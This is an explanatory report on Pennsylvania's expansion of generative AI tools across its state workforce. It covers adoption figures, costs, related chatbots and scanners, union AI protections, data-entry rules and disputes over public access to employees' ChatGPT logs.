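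The choice of product is unlikely to be the main reason Pennsylvania's employees reported larger time savings than those in other trials. North Carolina's employees also used ChatGPT and answered similar surveys, but reported smaller savings. Their pilot was much shorter, however, and their estimates were still rising when it ended.

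## The wider rollout, the union agreement and the data rules

When Shapiro presented the pilot's results on 21 March 2025, he promised to "involve more employees and give them more generative AI tools" from 1 June, as Trotter reported in *Shapiro touts AI program for state employees during visit to Carnegie Mellon* (2025). In August, OA spokesman Dan Egan told Hakas that the state was still exploring ways to expand access. Shapiro announced the expansion at a summit in Pittsburgh that autumn, making ChatGPT Enterprise and Microsoft's Copilot Chat available to any "qualified employee", according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Governor Shapiro Positions Pennsylvania as a National Leader in Responsible AI*.

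To qualify, employees must complete a course on responsible AI use from the non-profit InnovateUS. They can then take more specialised training. Egan said the state had to "cast a broad net" because employees' familiarity with AI varied widely, according to Government Technology's *Pennsylvania to Roll Out GenAI Tools Across State Workforce*.

New users may get less help than the pilot's participants, who had workshops with OpenAI's staff and weekly office hours. In its report on the pilot, Pennsylvania recommended training "AI ambassadors" to support colleagues in their departments and writing step-by-step instructions for easy uses. The state did not mention ambassadors in its later announcements of the rollout, but it helped launch the Prompting Lab, a weekly online practice session for public employees, in early 2026.

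### How many employees use the tools

By April 2026, more than 3,000 employees in 35 agencies were using generative AI and another 6,500 had enrolled in the training, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Expands Safe and Responsible AI Across State Government*. But the state's timeline of AI milestones lists more than 3,000 that month as the number who had completed the training required before they could start, so some of them may never have opened either tool. The gap between trained employees and users is probably not huge, since the governor's office had already counted about 2,500 users in February, according to WPSU's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials’ AI conversations may be limited* (2026).

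| Date | Completed training | Still enrolled | Reported users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 (Pittsburgh summit) | 1,300+ | 3,200 | Not given |
| Later in autumn 2025 | 1,500+ | 4,100 | Not given |
| February 2026 | Not given | Not given | About 2,500, including 300 with OpenAI licences |
| April 2026 | 3,000+ | 6,500 | 3,000+ |
| August 2026 | Not given | 6,000 | 3,000+, including 721 with ChatGPT Enterprise |

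The second row comes from the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Expands Artificial Intelligence Collaboration with Carnegie Mellon University*. In October 2025 the state also counted more than 5,000 employees who had "participated" in the training, most of whom must have signed up but not finished.

Growth since April 2026 is hard to judge. The Philadelphia Inquirer still reported "more than 3,000" users in August, but the number of qualified employees would have roughly doubled if even half of the 6,500 trainees had finished by then. In late September, Nihill repeated the April figures in *How Pennsylvania achieved a successful AI rollout* (2026). Either many trainees had not finished the course, or the state had not updated its total.

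The number of employees with ChatGPT Enterprise rose from about 300 in February to 721 in August. Those 721 were less than a quarter of the 3,000 reported users and under 1 percent of the governor's workforce of about 80,000. All the reported users made up just under 4 percent of that workforce. Massachusetts announced in February 2026 that it would offer ChatGPT to its entire executive branch of 40,000 people.

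The 721 ChatGPT Enterprise licences cost $25 a month each, or about $216,000 a year in total. That is $300 per person, compared with $617 in the pilot, which also covered training and support. Licences for the whole workforce would cost $24 million a year at the same rate. Copilot comes with the state's general Microsoft licence at no extra cost, which may explain why most employees use it instead.

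The pilot's results are harder to apply to the rollout because most of the new users do not have the product that the pilot tested. Copilot Chat is also more basic than Microsoft 365 Copilot, the paid product in the British trials. In its rollout announcements, the state repeats the pilot's 95-minute figure but does not report how much time the new users save or how often they open the tools.

### Separate systems for documents and unemployment claims

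In the same April announcement, the state described several AI systems that do different work from ChatGPT Enterprise and Copilot Chat. The Department of Human Services uses one to check documents that people upload, for example when they apply for food assistance. If a scan is blurry or irrelevant, the system warns the applicant, who can send a better one. It had scanned nearly 400,000 documents since October 2025 and flagged about 30 percent of them. The state did not report how many of those warnings were correct. The Board of Pardons uses AI to copy information from handwritten clemency applications into its tracking system.

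The Department of Labor & Industry relaunched two chatbots in June 2025, one on unemployment benefits and one on the unemployment taxes that employers pay. They use AI to recognise what someone is asking, then reply with an answer that staff have approved in advance, so they can pick the wrong answer but cannot invent one. If no approved answer fits, they pass the person to a staff member.

After the relaunch, the benefits chatbot handled enquiries on its own for about 65 percent more customers. The state did not give the underlying numbers, so the rise could partly reflect more people using the chatbot. It also did not say whether these customers got the help they needed. When it launched the pilot, the state promised that no resident would interact directly with ChatGPT. The chatbots are consistent with that promise because they do not write their own answers.

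The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that state employees use AI for document scanning, clemency applications and customer service requests, among other uses. But these systems' results provide little evidence of how useful a general chatbot is to an individual employee.

### The governor's letter and the side letter

SEIU Local 668 represents about 10,000 state workers, including social services caseworkers. When the state announced the pilot, the union's president, Steve Catanese, saw a familiar pattern of new technology putting his members' jobs at risk. He asked the state for job protections, and it agreed to talk. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the discussions ended in a deal, which pleasantly surprised him.

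The talks led to two documents in March 2025. In a letter of 21 March, Shapiro made eight commitments on AI to state employees in general. According to Route Fifty, he wrote that his administration would include union-covered employees in future pilots, and that it would adopt AI to improve efficiency and productivity, "not with the agenda of substituting Commonwealth employees with AI". The letter sets out Shapiro's policy, which a successor could abandon.

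The other document is a side letter, a binding agreement that supplements the main contract between an employer and a union. OA negotiated it with Local 668, according to *How the Pennsylvania government and a major union agreed to AI protections*, a case study by Partnership on AI, a non-profit that studies responsible uses of AI. A union can normally file a grievance if the employer breaches such an agreement, which gives Local 668's members firmer protection than the governor's promise.

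The agreement with the union defines a public employee as a person, which would presumably make it harder for the state to argue that software could fill an employee's position. The agreement also requires a "human in the loop", meaning that workers must "oversee, review, and guide" what AI tools produce so that it is accurate, fair and consistent with workplace standards.

*Bargaining Victory* (Miller and Conti-Cook, 2025) lists further protections: generative AI counts as a tool, humans must be involved at every step, not only at the end, and the state must guard against and monitor discriminatory effects on protected groups. The agreement has no end date, so it can outlast Shapiro's time in office. Miller and Conti-Cook advised Catanese during the process, which gives them a reason to present the result as a success. Their list also combines the governor's letter and the union agreement,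 so it does not show which document contains each term.

### What the agreement protects

None of these accounts mentions a ban on layoffs. If the union's advisers had won one, they would almost certainly have listed it near the top. The human-in-the-loop rule requires people to stay involved in the work, but it does not clearly specify how many. The state could comply while leaving vacancies unfilled and asking fewer people to check more AI-assisted work.

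New York has gone further through legislation. CSEA's *This Year in Albany 2025* (2025), a summary by a union of New York public employees, says that an earlier act protected state agency workers from displacement by AI. In 2025 legislators passed a bill to extend that protection to local governments, school districts and the state university. The bill covers layoffs, terminations and cuts to hours or pay.

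Catanese said his members' protections were not "fully guaranteed forever", but that almost no other public servants in the country had them. As far as he knew, no other state had given a union collectively bargained protections on AI. New York's protections seem stronger on layoffs, but they come from legislation, so they do not contradict him.

Catanese said most of his members have serious concerns about what AI means for their future, while others hope it will reduce their workload. The state says AI has made government more efficient without eliminating jobs. That may well be true so far, but fewer than 4 percent of the workforce uses the tools, so it is early to expect much effect on staffing.

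The side letter covers about one in eight of the governor's employees. The Butler Eagle (2023) reported that the state was still negotiating with 13 other unions when Local 668 and AFSCME, another large public-sector union, reached pay agreements in 2023. Members of those 13 unions are covered by the commitments in the governor's letter but not by Local 668's agreement. Partnership on AI suggests that other unions could copy the agreement's terms or bargain over the effects of AI on their own members. In 2026, Catanese said the protections were rare outside "our members at the state", which suggests that no other Pennsylvania state union had yet done so.

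In *These 3 Agreements Secured AI Protections for 30,000 Union Workers*, which also covers unions in Ireland and Italy, Partnership on AI concluded that labour leaders may need more outside help to design lasting protections against displacement. AI may change quickly and in ways a union cannot foresee when it negotiates. An agreement with no end date helps only if both sides keep revisiting its requirements.

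That is partly the job of the Generative AI Labor and Management Collaboration Group, which the side letter formally established. Its members are employees represented by Local 668 and managers from the Department of Human Services, and the state says they meet regularly. In the group's first year, they discussed how AI could help caseworkers, and the department and OA used their suggestions when they changed COMPASS, the website where residents apply for benefits. The changes were meant to speed up applications and reduce errors in food assistance payments.

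The state did not say which changes came from employees or whether the error rate fell. Its April 2026 account of the group did not mention any monitoring for discrimination. The group's managers all come from one department, while employees in 35 agencies have the tools. Unions have no seat on the Generative AI Governing Board, so the group can influence the state's AI policy but does not vote on the Board's recommendations.

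### Whether people will catch the errors

The human-in-the-loop rule works only if the person checking can recognise a mistake. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, questioned whether reviewers have enough training to "identify subtle or nonobvious errors". She also pointed to a tension between wanting AI to save time and checking its output carefully.

The pilot gives her concern some support. Participants caught the invented court cases and the false job requirement only because they checked, and nobody knows how many errors others missed. Participants reported that their most helpful uses of ChatGPT "required minimal review". Perhaps those answers were good or easy to check. But employees who get used to good answers may also start checking less carefully, and the time they save depends partly on how little they check.

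Cole Gessner of Carnegie Mellon's Block Center told Hakas that users should treat generative AI like a "summer intern" and double-check its work. That advice is easier to follow for a short email, which an employee can read in full, than for a summary of hundreds of pages, where finding an omission could mean reading the original.

### What employees may enter

OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT Enterprise bar it from training its models on what employees enter, which reduces the risk that a resident's details could appear in an answer to someone else, but the data still reaches OpenAI's systems. The state's policy is stricter and prohibits employees from entering personally identifying, confidential or nonpublic information into AI tools.

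This difference may help explain why participants in the pilot were still unsure what they could upload. The state had chosen the product for its security, but participants could not use it for much of the information that security is supposed to protect. One participant had ideas for using ChatGPT but was "not sure what I'm allowed to upload into the tool". Another asked for more examples and clearer limits. In response, the state recommended a plain list of "GenAI dos and don'ts".

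A general rule is also hard to apply to documents such as draft policies and internal emails, which may contain nothing personal but still be nonpublic. An employee who reads the rule strictly would have to keep them out of ChatGPT, even though drafting and summarising were among its main uses in the pilot.

The limits matter particularly for casework, because a caseworker's files are mostly personal information. A caseworker could ask ChatGPT to explain a public benefits rule or draft a standard letter with the details left blank, but not to summarise a family's file or find inconsistencies in an application. Removing names would use up some of the time saved and might not be enough, since a person's circumstances can identify them. Catanese said the data restrictions were one reason some benefits for his members were not yet clear.

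The document scanner presumably works under different data rules, since it examines files that applicants upload. The state did not explain in its April announcement what data protections apply to the scanner.

### Disclosure and public records

State policy limits both what employees may enter into AI tools and what they may do with the answers. Employees must review and verify anything AI generates, and they may not leave decisions to it. OA's 2026 guidance on hiring allows managers and applicants to use AI for drafting, practice and summaries, but prohibits using it to choose whom to hire or to answer interview questions.

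Employees must also disclose when they use generative AI, even for part of a text, and name the system and version, according to WPSU. Outsiders have little way to check whether they do. In 2025 the public radio station WITF requested ChatGPT logs from more than two dozen state agencies. The governor's office refused, arguing that the chats were personal working notes and internal deliberations before a decision. In February 2026 the state's Office of Open Records largely agreed.

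The ruling does not exempt every chat. Melissa Melewsky, a lawyer for the Pennsylvania NewsMedia Association, argued that chat logs are public unless an agency proves otherwise, and that a policy written with AI remains a public record. But the state allows employees to use AI only for drafts that a person then reviews. If they follow that rule, most of their chats could qualify as preliminary work and stay private.

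WITF obtained one log, in which an employee asked ChatGPT to summarise an article on zoning reform and explain what other states had done. Some of the answer resembled passages in Shapiro's Housing Action Plan, which did not disclose any use of AI. The administration replied that the summary had not meaningfully influenced the plan, so it had nothing to disclose. That is plausible, because housing advocates commonly propose the same reforms. But this reasoning lets the administration judge when research with AI has influenced a document enough to require disclosure.

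In Washington state, where reporters had more access, the radio station KNKX obtained thousands of pages of local officials' ChatGPT conversations and found that many documents written with AI lacked the label that state guidelines required. The finding shows why Philip Hensley-Robin of Common Cause Pennsylvania, a group that campaigns for open government, wants more evidence that Pennsylvania's employees follow their rules, though it does not show that they break them.

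### Whether the benefits justify the risks

Cole von Glahn, an analyst at the Environmental Policy Innovation Center, questioned the expansion itself. He told Hakas in August 2025 that he could see useful roles for generative AI in government but was "not convinced that those ways outweigh the risks". He considered older AI techniques well established and thought machines could help check permit applications, which follow fixed rules.

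Mark Fagan, who teaches at Harvard's Kennedy School, is more optimistic, but he thinks governments should start by finding out where their services work badly, then use AI only where it is the best solution, not just a possible one. The document scanner fits that approach fairly well because it addresses a known cause of delay. The pilot fits it less well because the state gave employees a general chatbot and waited to see what they would do with it.

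Sharma also worries that once a government has invested in AI, officials with tight budgets may be tempted to spend less on staff. She said politicians are also reluctant to announce that a pilot was a mistake. Bry Pardoe, the state's chief information officer, replied in general terms that the state was being "thoughtful and deliberate" about where it used AI.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, defended the state's approach more specifically. He told Nihill that a pilot lets an organisation discover problems such as inaccuracy before every employee has the tool and false information can spread widely. Pennsylvania learned about ChatGPT's errors this way, but most of the employees who have joined since use Copilot Chat, and the state appears not to have published a similar study of that tool.
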